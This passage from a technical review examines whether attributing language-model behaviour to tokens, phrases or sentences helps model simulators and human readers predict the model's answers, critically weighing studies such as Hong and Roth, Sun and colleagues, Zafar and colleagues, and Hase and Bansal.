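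That may be roughly what happened. The remark singles out "Arthur" as the word that matters in the sentence. This is reasonable for explaining the first answer, but when the simulator predicts the second, it draws attention away from the rest of the sentence, including facts the follow-up may ask about. If this is the reason, the drop depends on the task as much as on the level of detail. The extra detail might help with a follow-up that depended on the named word, such as the same question about an edited passage in which someone else holds the patent.

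The limit on output length may also have affected the results. Hong and Roth allowed the simulator 512 tokens and recorded an empty prediction when they could not find an answer in its output. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which produces hidden text before its reply. If that text counted towards the limit, GPT-5-mini could have more often reached the limit before answering when given a more complicated explanation. The number of empty predictions in each condition would show whether this happened.

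A second simulator casts some doubt on whether the drop is general. Hong and Roth retested the six explanations for Llama with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another developer. The sentence and the combined explanation each gained 3.9 points, while the token alone lost 0.1, so adding the token to the sentence caused no drop. But the sentence's gain was less than a quarter of the 16.9 points it produced with GPT-5-mini. If the token had halved this smaller gain, the difference would have been only about 23 predictions, which could be hidden by chance variation. The DeepSeek-R1 result therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that adding a token makes a sentence less helpful.

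The fall in the advantage of sentences over tokens, from 16.9 points to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1, is at least as important for the main claim. Sentences still do better, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the simulator. The gain from step-by-step reasoning fell less, from 24.0 points to 17.9.

The two simulators also made very different predictions. With the sentence explanation, they gave the same answer for only 29% of the items and agreed on whether the target would answer or reply "NA" for only 40%. With the step-by-step reasoning, these figures were 53% and 77%. One would expect such wide disagreement if neither simulator had the passage and each handled the gap differently, for example by guessing from memory or replying "NA". Hong and Roth note that with the rewritten explanations, where agreement was lowest, DeepSeek-R1 predicted "NA" much more often than GPT-5-mini. Explanations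 in this experiment may work partly by making a simulator more likely to treat the follow-up as answerable.

### Students trained on the explanations

Hong and Roth also used the student protocol, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the student. One copy learned to reproduce the target's answers, and the other learned to reproduce both the answers and the explanations. At test time, both copies received the passage and the follow-up question, without explanations. The table shows how much better the second copy predicted the target's answers than the first, again measured by exact match.

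| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Both | −1.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

No attribution format gave a meaningful gain at any level. Step-by-step reasoning did (+15.3 for Llama and +3.3 for Mistral), so the students could learn from some explanations.

This test differs from the first in two ways. The student certainly has the passage, so a quoted sentence can't help by supplying missing text. The student also has no explanation during the test, so it can benefit only if the explanations taught it something general about the target. The sentence's gain disappeared, which fits the view that GPT-5-mini had mostly been using the sentence as reading material, but the lack of an explanation during the test could be responsible instead.

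Another reason for caution is that Pruthi and colleagues' students, which did learn from highlights, did so through their attention or by labelling tokens, whereas Hong and Roth's student had to write out a template with a sentence copied into it. It may have learned to copy sentences well without connecting this to its answers. A student trained on the target's answers may also have already learned that the answer tends to be in the sentence that matches the question, so an explanation pointing to that sentence would add nothing.

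Even so, the result narrows the main finding. The top sentence helps GPT-5-mini when it can read the sentence while predicting, but the student test gives no evidence that what the sentence conveys about the target carries over to new questions. Hong and Roth suggest that the two tests measure different aspects of usefulness. They also found that gains in the two tests were weakly or even negatively correlated for the template explanations, but the student gains are so close to zero that their order is mostly noise.

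### Newer models and a related test

No replication or revised version with the passage in the printed prompts appears to have come out by early October 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer targets. This could be done, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests 18 target models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with GPT-5 mini as one of its five simulators. It finds that explanations often help to predict these models' answers. But the explanations are the models' own accounts of their decisions, so the results don't help to determine whether a sentence or a token is the better unit of attribution.

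Word scores can sometimes help a model simulator, despite Hong and Roth's results. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where simulators do see the text whose label they must predict, word scores from LIME gave Qwen-3.5-9B a small but statistically significant gain.

The closest thing to a second test is a University of Vienna master's thesis supervised by Roth, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026). It compared sentences with phrases, also using MExGen. The target was DistilBART, a small, older model that summarises BBC news articles in one sentence. The simulator was Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge other models' outputs. It read three example articles with DistilBART's summaries, then a new article with five candidate summaries, and had to pick the one DistilBART had written. In the explained conditions, the prompt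 also listed the sentences or phrases that had most influenced DistilBART's summaries of the three examples. Since the full articles were already in the prompt, the explanations added no new text.

Neither sentences nor phrases helped Selene-1-Mini choose correctly. On 200 test articles, it was right 6.2% of the time without explanations, 5.8% with the top sentence and 6.8% with the top two. It was right 4.2% of the time with one phrase from each selected sentence and 4.5% with two. Urban considers none of these differences statistically significant.

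All of these scores are far below the 20% expected from random guessing. Selene-1-Mini picked Llama-3's long, fluent summary more than 80% of the time, whatever explanation it had, so its scores are weak evidence about the explanations. The result fits the suspicion that naming an important sentence adds little when the text is already visible, but it would look the same if Selene-1-Mini had ignored the explanations.

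Urban's analysis of individual items suggests that sentences and phrases can fail for different reasons. News articles put the main facts first, so the top sentences were often the opening ones, which every summariser uses. Knowing that DistilBART relied on them did not distinguish it from the other summarisers. Phrases could mislead a simulator. In an article about a police raid, one of DistilBART's top phrases described a charge of possessing a Class A drug with intent to supply. DistilBART had shortened this to "a drugs raid", while Llama-3 had copied the phrase almost exactly, so a simulator that looked for the phrase in the candidate summaries would wrongly choose Llama-3's.

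Removing the Llama-3 summaries brought the scores above chance, which was then 25%. On 100 articles, Selene-1-Mini identified DistilBART's summary 32.2% of the time without explanations, 34.6% with the top two sentences and 33.4% with the top two phrases. These scores varied by 2 to 4 points from run to run, so the differences are too small to show whether sentences or phrases help more.

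## Comparisons that show the same number of words

Hong and Roth compared units of very unequal length. A fair test of unit size has to show the same number of words at each size, because extra words can help a simulator even if they weren't chosen carefully. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They showed people between 10% and 50% of the words in a film review and asked them to guess the label a model had given it. When the model had selected the words, the readers' F1 score on negative reviews rose from 0.61 with 10% of the words to 0.78 with 50%. With random words, it rose from 0.62 to 0.70, a gain nearly half as large.

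The simplest way to compare explanations of equal length is to select the same number of tokens from the same scores by two different rules. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) selected either the highest-scoring tokens, wherever they stood, or the run of neighbouring tokens with the highest total score. They then trained a separate classifier on only the extracted text. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) repeats the comparison and finds that runs make the classifier worse for most attribution methods. On film reviews, using a run instead of scattered tokens lowered the classifier's F1 score from 87.9 to 83.2 when the token scores came from attention weights and their gradients. It raised the F1 score from 59.7 to 82.5 with integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each token as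 the input changes from a blank to the full text.

The rise probably occurs because, when the scores are poor, scattered tokens chosen by score are useless, while a run of the same length is still readable text. Coarse units may therefore help when the scores are bad but not when they are good. These classifiers learned to predict the correct label of each text, not a target model's answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulation.

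### Tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, matched the budget in a test of simulation itself. Their inputs have two parts. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the target model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it makes the same decision about a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia. Such answers depend on how the parts relate, so Sun and colleagues included units that join a piece of one part to a piece of the other. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the paper, illustrates the three types with a claim about the Rodney King riots:

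| Unit | Possible top units |
|---|---|
| Single token | "Rodney"; "California"; "USA" |
| Pair of tokens | "Rodney" with "Rodney"; "USA" with "California" |
| Pair of spans | "Rodney King riots" with "Rodney King riots"; "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County" |

The span explanation sets the budget. If each word is one token, the first pair of spans in the table contains six tokens, three in the claim and three in the evidence. The single-token explanation then gets its six highest-scoring tokens. The token-pair explanation gets as many pairs as it takes to cover six distinct tokens, which is three if no two pairs share a token and more if some do. In symbols, let T(k) be the set of distinct tokens in the top k units of a given type. Sun and colleagues choose the number of units for each type so that

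|T_token(k₁)| = |T_pair(k₂)| = |T_span(k)|.

The budget for each input depends on the length of its top spans. A new pair can add two tokens, so the number of tokens shown as pairs may sometimes differ from the budget by one.

To build the spans, Sun and colleagues link each token in one part to the tokens in the other, using the token pair's score as the strength of the link. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for analysing networks, then looks for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Within a group, neighbouring tokens in each part form a span, and the two spans form a pair. According to the text, the span pair's score is the average score of its token pairs, but the printed formula divides by the number of tokens instead. That would favour long spans, because two three-word spans would score three times as high as two single words with the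 same average.

The scores come from Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, each of which has a version for pairs of tokens. The Shapley version, for example, scores each token given that the other is present, then averages the two results. The target models are BERT and BART, each trained for both tasks. Two models, two tasks and three techniques make 12 cases.

### What the simulators gained

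For each type of explanation in each case, Sun and colleagues trained a simulator with the same architecture as the target to predict the target's answers. The simulator read the whole input, with symbols around the tokens or spans in the explanation and a number for each one's rank. The budget here therefore limits only how much text the explanation marks. A baseline simulator trained on the same inputs without marks reached F1 scores of 84.7 on SNLI and 80.0 on FEVER for BERT, and about 5 and 7 points less for BART. The table shows the gains over these baselines in F1 points.

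| Target and task | Scoring technique | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Shapley | 2.7 | 1.9 | **3.2** |
| BERT, SNLI | Attention | 1.0 | 0.6 | **2.0** |
| BERT, SNLI | Integrated gradients | 1.3 | 1.1 | **4.2** |
| BERT, FEVER | Shapley | **3.9** | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| BERT, FEVER | Attention | 2.2 | 3.9 | **5.2** |
| BERT, FEVER | Integrated gradients | 1.7 | 4.3 | **5.1** |
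| BART, SNLI | Shapley | **8.3** | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| BART, SNLI | Attention | 1.5 | 4.3 | **7.4** |
| BART, SNLI | Integrated gradients | 5.9 | 4.7 | **6.6** |
| BART, FEVER | Shapley | 6.7 | 5.5 | **7.2** |
| BART, FEVER | Attention | 1.6 | 2.5 | **2.7** |
| BART, FEVER | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.3 | **1.8** |

Sun and colleagues write that span pairs gave the highest simulatability in 9 of the 12 cases, but their published scores show 10. In the other two, both with Shapley values, single tokens scored higher by 0.1 and 0.4 points. Span pairs improved on the baseline by up to 7.9 points, though the largest gain in the table, 8.3, came from single tokens. The average gains are 4.8 points for span pairs, 3.1 for single tokens and 3.0 for token pairs.

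Sun and colleagues also tried listing the selected words after the input instead of marking them inside it. With this format, span pairs came first in 8 of 12 cases, all six for BART but only two of six for BERT. The average gains were 4.2 points for span pairs, 2.9 for tokens and 2.2 for token pairs.

Many of the differences within a row are too small to mean much. The simulators' training, development and test items all came from a sample of at most 4,000. If 1,000 of them were left for testing and a simulator was right on 85%, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 1.1 points. The pattern across rows is more convincing than any single row, although the rows are not independent because they share test items.

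A harder problem is that the simulators saw explanations of the same items they had to predict. The choice of which words to mark can leak the target's answer, although Sun and colleagues consider the marks safe because they add no text. Pruthi and colleagues removed explanations before the test to avoid this risk. If the marks tend to fall on matching words when the target's answer is implication and on clashing words when it is contradiction, a trained simulator could learn to read the answer from the marks. Paired spans might make this pattern easier to read. Some of the gains may therefore come from leaked answers, and that portion could be larger for spans.

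### Longer units or visible relations

A pair of spans has longer pieces than a single token, and it also shows which piece of one part goes with which piece of the other. If span pairs beat single tokens, either difference could be the cause. Token pairs also show relations, so comparing them with span pairs is a cleaner test of length. This comparison also keeps the scoring technique constant, because span-pair scores are built from token-pair scores, while single-token scores are calculated separately.

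Span pairs beat token pairs in all 12 cases with marks (by an average of 1.7 points) and in 10 of 12 with lists (by an average of 2.0). But token pairs beat single tokens in only 9 of 24 comparisons. Showing a relation between isolated words therefore doesn't seem to help much, and the advantage of span pairs probably comes more from the longer pieces. This is better evidence for coarser units than Hong and Roth's, because selecting more text can't explain the advantage.

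Holding the number of words fixed doesn't isolate the effect of unit length, because longer units also mean fewer units. Six tokens can make one pair of spans, with two sets of symbols and one rank, or at least three pairs of tokens, with six sets of symbols and three or more ranks. The single pair of spans may be easier for the simulator to process. That would be a real benefit of coarse units, but it would depend on the layout, and the results do change with layout. For BERT on SNLI with integrated gradients, single tokens gained 1.3 points when the explanation marked them and 3.7 when it listed them.

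Sun and colleagues also did not test single spans. Units can be short or long, and single or paired. The study covers only three of these four combinations, so we can't tell from its data whether long units help only when the explanation also shows how they relate. Single spans are the relevant case for a film review, which has no second part to pair with. The results support phrases over words, but the study did not test whole sentences, so we can't compare them with phrases.

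It also covers only two small, old models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* leaves the study's scientific content unchanged, so it adds no newer models. Another of its chapters suggests that the value of relations depends on the task. In that chapter, the same three types of unit served as cues for a model that explains its own answers. Paired units improved the faithfulness of these explanations most on sentence pairs from SNLI, where the answer depends on comparing two texts. Single tokens worked best when the model had to pick the more sensible of two statements.

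### Removing the marked text or keeping only that

Sun and colleagues also kept the number of words equal in their fidelity tests, because removing more words makes the answer more likely to change. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that select text, had already noted that some fidelity results depend on the length of the selection.

One test masks the marked tokens and checks whether the target changes its answer. Single tokens did best in 7 of 12 cases and token pairs in the other 5. The other test masks everything except the marked tokens and checks whether the answer stays the same. In this test, span pairs did best in 7 cases and single tokens in 3.

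The invented film review shows how this split can arise. With a budget of four words, a phrase explanation can select "the jokes fall flat", which has a score of −0.36. A token explanation can select "flat", "wanders" and "asleep", which add up to −0.72 and use only three words. Removing the tokens therefore takes away more of what pushed the model towards "negative". But if the model sees only the selected words, the phrase is a clear complaint, unlike the separate tokens, because it includes words that matter little alone but make the rest intelligible.

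The second result is less certain than the first because the scoring is described inconsistently. The formula gives a point when the answer stays the same, so higher scores should be better, but according to the chart captions, lower scores are better. The appendix describes averaging changes in the prediction, which fits the captions. If the charts show the formula's scores and Sun and colleagues ranked them by the captions, their ranking is reversed. They also report that single tokens consistently did better than randomly chosen text on FEVER in this test, while span pairs did not do so reliably.

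### Entropy as a measure of complexity

Sun and colleagues also ask how simple each explanation is, and measure this by the entropy of its scores. They ignore the signs, divide each score by the total to get its share p, and calculate

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is low when a few units have most of the total score and high when the scores are even. Four equal scores give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94.

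Adding neighbouring scores together makes an explanation look simpler by this measure. Take two scores with the same sign and shares p and q. Their sum has the share p + q, the other shares stay as they were, and the entropy falls by

p ln((p + q)/p) + q ln((p + q)/q).

Neither term can be negative, since p + q is at least as large as p and as q, so merging two shares can't raise the entropy. Merging two of the 0.1 shares above, for example, lowers it from 0.94 to 0.80. But merging scores with opposite signs can raise the entropy, because they cancel. The scores 1.0, −0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.01, and merging the first two leaves three equal scores with an entropy of 1.10.

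The length of the list also matters. The highest possible entropy of n scores is ln n, so the eighty token scores of the film review could reach 4.38 and its four sentence scores only 1.39. If lists of different lengths were compared, coarse explanations would nearly always look better because their entropy would be lower. Sun and colleagues therefore cut every list for a given input to the number of span pairs found in that input. For BERT on SNLI, the maximum they report is 2.62, which corresponds to about 14 equal scores. Their span scores are averages, so merging can raise or lower the entropy, but the lists must still be the same length.

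With lists of equal length, span pairs and single tokens have similar average entropies over the 12 cases, at 2.23 and 2.33. Token pairs average 2.63 and have the highest entropy in nine cases. Cutting the lists to equal length may contribute to this difference. Two texts of 10 and 15 tokens contain 25 single tokens but 150 possible pairs, and the top 14 of 150 scores will often be closer together than the top 14 of 25.

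This control holds the number of units constant but not the number of words, so 14 pairs of spans can contain several times as many words as 14 tokens. Entropy does not reflect the extra words, and measuring the effort of reading them requires human participants (see "What human readers can use").

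## What human readers can use

A common argument for coarse explanations starts from the limits of human memory:

1. People can hold only a few items in mind at once.
2. An explanation by tokens presents many scattered items.
3. Grouping the tokens into phrases or sentences reduces the number of items.
4. People predict a model better when they have fewer items to deal with.

If all four claims are true, grouping should improve people's predictions. The evidence is stronger for some claims than others, and much of it comes from experiments that did not measure how well people predict a language model's answers.

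### The limit on memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items at once in working memory, which stores what they are currently thinking about. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the figure to about four for tasks in which people cannot rehearse or combine the items. Both estimates support the claim that people can hold only a few items at once.

What counts as one item is harder to define, because it depends on what the reader already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping reduces nine letters to three chunks, but only for readers who know the agencies.

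Similarly, a sentence counts as one unit of an explanation but may be several chunks in a reader's mind. The second sentence of the film review contains complaints about the plot, the jokes and the leads, so one reader may have to remember three chunks. Another may summarize it as "it goes wrong after ten minutes" and remember only one. We therefore can't tell from the number of units how much of a reader's memory an explanation takes up.

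Working memory also matters less when the explanation stays in view, because a reader can look back at a highlighted review instead of remembering the highlights. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants could not look back at the explained examples while making predictions. But remembering lessons from 16 examples also uses long-term memory, to which Miller's and Cowan's limits don't apply.

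### How people read highlighted words

The designer of a token-based explanation chooses how many tokens to show. Highlighting 10% of the film review marks eight words, which is more than either limit, while listing the top three words stays within both. Designers could therefore answer the memory argument by showing fewer tokens.

People also misjudge what word highlights mean. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with a shade of red behind each word. The shade supposedly showed how much the word had influenced a model that judges sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so they were unrelated to the words' length or meaning.

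Darker words got higher ratings, and the shade had by far the strongest effect. But other things mattered too:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. A longer sentence usually contains a wider range of shades, which may have made participants reluctant to give any one word a top rating.
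- **Repeated exposure.** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences, so the same shade looked more important late in the session than at the start.
- **The reader's own opinion.** Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than their shade called for. Participants seem to have partly answered an easier question, which is how much the word mattered to them.

Participants also judged each shade relative to the others. One explained a low rating for the word "Best" by saying that the other words in the sentence were a deeper red.

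Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure again affected the ratings, although the ratings levelled off after about half of the sentences. In a third experiment, with 60 participants and real scores from integrated gradients, only word length had a clear effect. Showing the scores as bars instead of shades removed that effect.

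These experiments covered only single words. If a larger coloured area makes a unit look more important, the effect could be stronger for highlighted sentences, because their lengths can differ by dozens of words. A bar next to each sentence would avoid the problem.

A word's neighbours can also change how important it looks. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with Wikipedia sentences. They tested, for example, whether a dark shade on "New" changes how important "York" looks. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the two form a grammatical unit and occur together unusually often.

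When words were shaded at random, 64 participants rated a moderately shaded word as more important if the word before it was darker and in the same phrase. They rated it as less important if a darker word on either side was outside the phrase. When the shades showed real SHAP scores, the following word in the same phrase had the clearest effect on 36 other participants, raising some ratings and lowering others.

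Neighbouring words had a weak effect compared with a word's own shade, and the effect wasn't consistent between the two experiments. Still, the results suggest that readers don't interpret each word separately, even when the explanation shades each word separately. A participant in the study by Schuff and colleagues complained that "it" is meaningless outside the phrase "care of it". Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should stay at the level of words, but they didn't test shading whole phrases. Giving a phrase one shade would at least stop the words inside it from distorting each other's apparent importance, though neighbouring phrases could still affect how readers see it.

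Nobody in either study had to predict the model's answer, so we don't know how much these misreadings would reduce a simulator's accuracy. The effect may be small if an edit replaces "New York" with "Boston", since the reader only needs to know that the name matters, but it could be larger if the edit changes just one of the two words.

### Giving a group a name

Doshi-Velez and Kim later helped test how cognitive chunks affect readers. The explanations in these experiments were short lists of rules about what an imaginary alien likes to eat or which medicines suit it. Participants had no prior knowledge of the alien, so they had to rely on the rules.

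In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave participants the rules, some facts about the alien and a recommendation. Participants had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Some rules contained a group of conditions, which the explanation either spelled out or named. Here is a simplified example:

| Version | Rules |
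|---|---|
| Spelled out | If it is the weekend and the alien is checking the news or coughing, it wants fruit and grains. |
| Named | If the alien is checking the news or coughing, it is "windy". If it is the weekend and "windy", the alien wants fruit and grains. |

Narayanan and colleagues expected names to save time, since a short name replaces a long clause. Lage and colleagues expected the same when they extended the experiment to three tasks. The tasks were checking a recommendation, as in the original experiment, predicting the recommendation (forward simulation), and saying whether a change to one of the facts would change the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation.

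Both teams also varied the number of lines, the number of items a rule recommends, the number of groups, and how often the same condition appears. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly, according to the fitted regressions. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| Change | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
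| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more recommended item in a rule | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more group of conditions | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Naming the groups | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |

Lage and colleagues summarise the added time as about 20 seconds for new chunks and about 10 for greater length. These figures cover the whole range they tested: going from one chunk to five added about 24 seconds, or 6 per extra chunk, and going from two lines to ten added about 9. The effects of the number of chunks and of naming them were statistically significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in only one, and the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which.

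Naming a group slowed readers down in all four experiments that tested it, partly because each name needs a line to define it. The explanations contained three groups on average, so naming them added about three lines. Going by the time per line in the table, those lines would account for most of the delay that Narayanan and colleagues found, but only about a third of the delay in the later study. The rest may come from finding the definition, remembering it and returning to the rule. Lage and colleagues suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might make the definitions easier to find.

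This counts against the claim that grouping reduces the number of items, because a named group is itself a new item and the reader still has to deal with the conditions it stands for. An explanation of the film review could have the same problem if it grouped "wanders", "flat" and "asleep" under "boredom". A reader who wanted to know the effect of deleting "asleep" would have to look up which words the heading covers.

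But the result is weaker evidence about phrases and sentences, because a fluent reader already knows what "asleep for an hour" means. The names in the experiments were arbitrary, since nobody would guess that "windy" covers coughing. Neither team compared familiar groups with new ones, so familiar groups may still save readers time even if new ones slow them down.

The changes had little effect on accuracy, and none of the effects were statistically significant in the later experiments. In the earlier experiments, accuracy fell slightly as the list got longer and, if anything, rose with the number of groups. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully.

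Accuracy may also have stayed level because both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed. Under that instruction, a harder explanation takes longer to use without producing more mistakes. In pilot studies, participants who had to answer quickly made many more errors. Both teams also dropped people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 participants in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. Less careful readers might well have made more mistakes with the complicated explanations.

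People were mostly less satisfied with explanations that took longer to use. They found explanations harder to use when they had more lines or more groups. They also tended to prefer groups without names, though this was clear in only one version of the later study. Crowdworkers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may simply have preferred explanations they could use quickly.

In the later study, questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and participants got more of them wrong. Lage and colleagues think people first work out the original answer and then repeat the process with the change. People may therefore have less attention left for the explanation in counterfactual simulation of a language model than in forward simulation.

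The alien rules determine the answer completely, so a patient reader can always get it right, whereas feature attribution scores for a review are only partial evidence of what the model will do with another text. The experiments therefore show how much effort it takes to read a structured explanation, which can't be inferred from the entropy of its scores. They don't show how much people would learn about a model from the explanation.

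### Fewer items and better predictions

The best evidence that people predict a model better with fewer items comes from a study of apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict a model's price estimates for apartments in New York. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, with a weight for each feature, and others saw only its predictions.

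All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same predictions after rounding. Any difference between groups must therefore come from how the experiment presented the model. The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. Those given a model practised on ten apartments, then estimated what it would predict for twelve others.

People who saw the formula with two features best predicted the model's answers. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the formula with eight features did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the success of the short formula, which they had predicted.

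The formula with eight weights gives every prediction exactly, but most people can't do eight multiplications in their heads and add up the results. Participants without the formula could go by the predictions they had seen during practice. Those with the formula may have tried to do the arithmetic and done it badly, when a rough guess would have been better.

Too much detail may also distract readers from things they would otherwise notice. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who saw a formula were less likely to correct this mistake. The difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when a message pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests the formula had distracted people from them. The difference also shrank in the third experiment, where people estimated the price before they saw the model.

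These results support the claim that fewer items help people predict, but they don't show whether grouping items helps. The model with two features left out the other six instead of merging them into larger units, which is more like showing the top two tokens than showing a sentence. If people are limited by the number of items, a short list of tokens could help as much as a short list of phrases.

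The model was also a simple sum, so two features could reproduce its predictions. Language models are rarely that simple. In the film review, "flat" and "wanders" are the strongest words, but a reader who knows only about those two can't tell how removing the sentence about the sleeping man will affect the model's answer.

### Highlighted words against highlighted sentences

Zafar and colleagues, whose robustness tests appear under "How scores change when words are grouped", also tested word-level and sentence-level explanations on people. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, or whether extracts from Wikipedia articles were promotional or neutral in tone. One group saw plain text, another saw the words that had most influenced a BERT classifier, and a third saw the most influential sentences.

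Zafar and colleagues highlighted 10% of each text, either as separate words or as sentences, and cut off any highlighted sentence that went over the limit. In an average film review of 232 words, that is about 23 separate words or roughly one sentence. Readers could also see the rest of the text, so highlighting sentences couldn't help by supplying missing information.

The table shows how often participants chose the correct label, and how long they took over 50 texts.

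| Highlights | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, minutes | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 35 | 0.62 | 38 |
| Words | 0.80 | 35 | 0.61 | 52 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 35 | 0.65 | 34 |

On both kinds of text, people were four percentage points more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words. On film reviews, however, they were most accurate with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for highlights to help. That could explain why highlighted sentences gave no benefit, but not why highlighted words lowered accuracy by seven points. Scattered highlights may have drawn people's attention to strong words and away from what the reviewer was saying about them.

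Zafar and colleagues describe sentences as significantly better than words, but their tests don't support this for accuracy. They required a p-value below 0.017 because they made several comparisons, and the comparison of words with sentences gave 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia.

Even these values are probably too low. The film review experiment produced 2,150 labels and the Wikipedia one 1,950, but each participant labelled 50 texts, so only 12 to 15 people worked in each condition. Some people are more careful than others, so labels from one person are likely to resemble each other, but the published tests treat every label as independent. If labels from the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard errors would be nearly twice as large. The seven-point drop from plain reviews to highlighted words would then be about 1.9 standard errors instead of about 3.5.

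The times are also uncertain. On Wikipedia, people took 18 minutes longer with highlighted words than with highlighted sentences, which would matter a lot in practice, but individual times varied widely. If the published figures for this variation are standard deviations across participants, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors. A few slow readers who saw highlighted words could account for much of the difference.

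The main limitation for the question of prediction is that participants labelled the texts and did not predict the classifier's answers. Zafar and colleagues chose this task partly because the classifier, BERT, was right on 92% of film reviews and 94% of Wikipedia articles, so predicting its answer is almost the same as finding the correct label. They also argue that in practice people often use such highlights to help them label texts.

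But a reader who understands the classifier should be able to predict its mistakes, and in this experiment they would lose points for giving those wrong answers. Suppose BERT wrongly calls a sarcastic review positive because of the word "brilliant". Highlighting "brilliant" could help a reader predict that mistake, but in the labelling task it can only lead them to repeat it. Word highlights might therefore do better in a test of prediction than they did here.

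Highlighted sentences may also help because a person can read and judge them directly. A sentence that sums up the review will help someone label the text even if the classifier hardly used it. In the same paper's fidelity test, single words scored better than sentences as descriptions of the classifier, even though sentences helped people more.

### How rarely explanations help people predict a text classifier

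Hase and Bansal asked people to predict a text classifier's answers, and chose test items where knowing the correct label didn't help. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with film reviews and with records of individuals, from which a model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME showed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of certain words, that nearly guarantees the model's answer. The prototype method showed a similar example from the training data along with the most important features. The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the answer flipped. The fifth combined the other four. The table shows the simulatability gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for forward and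 counterfactual tests together.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME significantly improved people's predictions of the model's answers for personal records, but no explanation method did so for film reviews, where people's accuracy without explanations was 62.7%. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the prototype method gave a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

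LIME may have worked better on personal records because the same features appear in every record. A reader who learns that education has a large weight can use this for the next person, but learning that "flat" has a large weight helps only if the next review contains "flat". Sentence weights would be even less reusable, because almost no sentence appears in two reviews. Coarse units should therefore be less useful for predicting answers to new texts, unless they reveal something more general, such as that the model gives the most weight to the reviewer's conclusion. This matters less in counterfactual simulation, because most of the original text remains.

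The film review results don't compare levels of granularity. The reviews were short excerpts that the classifier treated as single sentences, so a sentence-level explanation would have highlighted the whole input. With 181 to 320 answers per method, the confidence intervals were around 10 points on either side, so a four-point advantage for sentences would have been too small to detect in a comparison of the same size. About 2,300 independent predictions for each level would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage when accuracy is around 62%.

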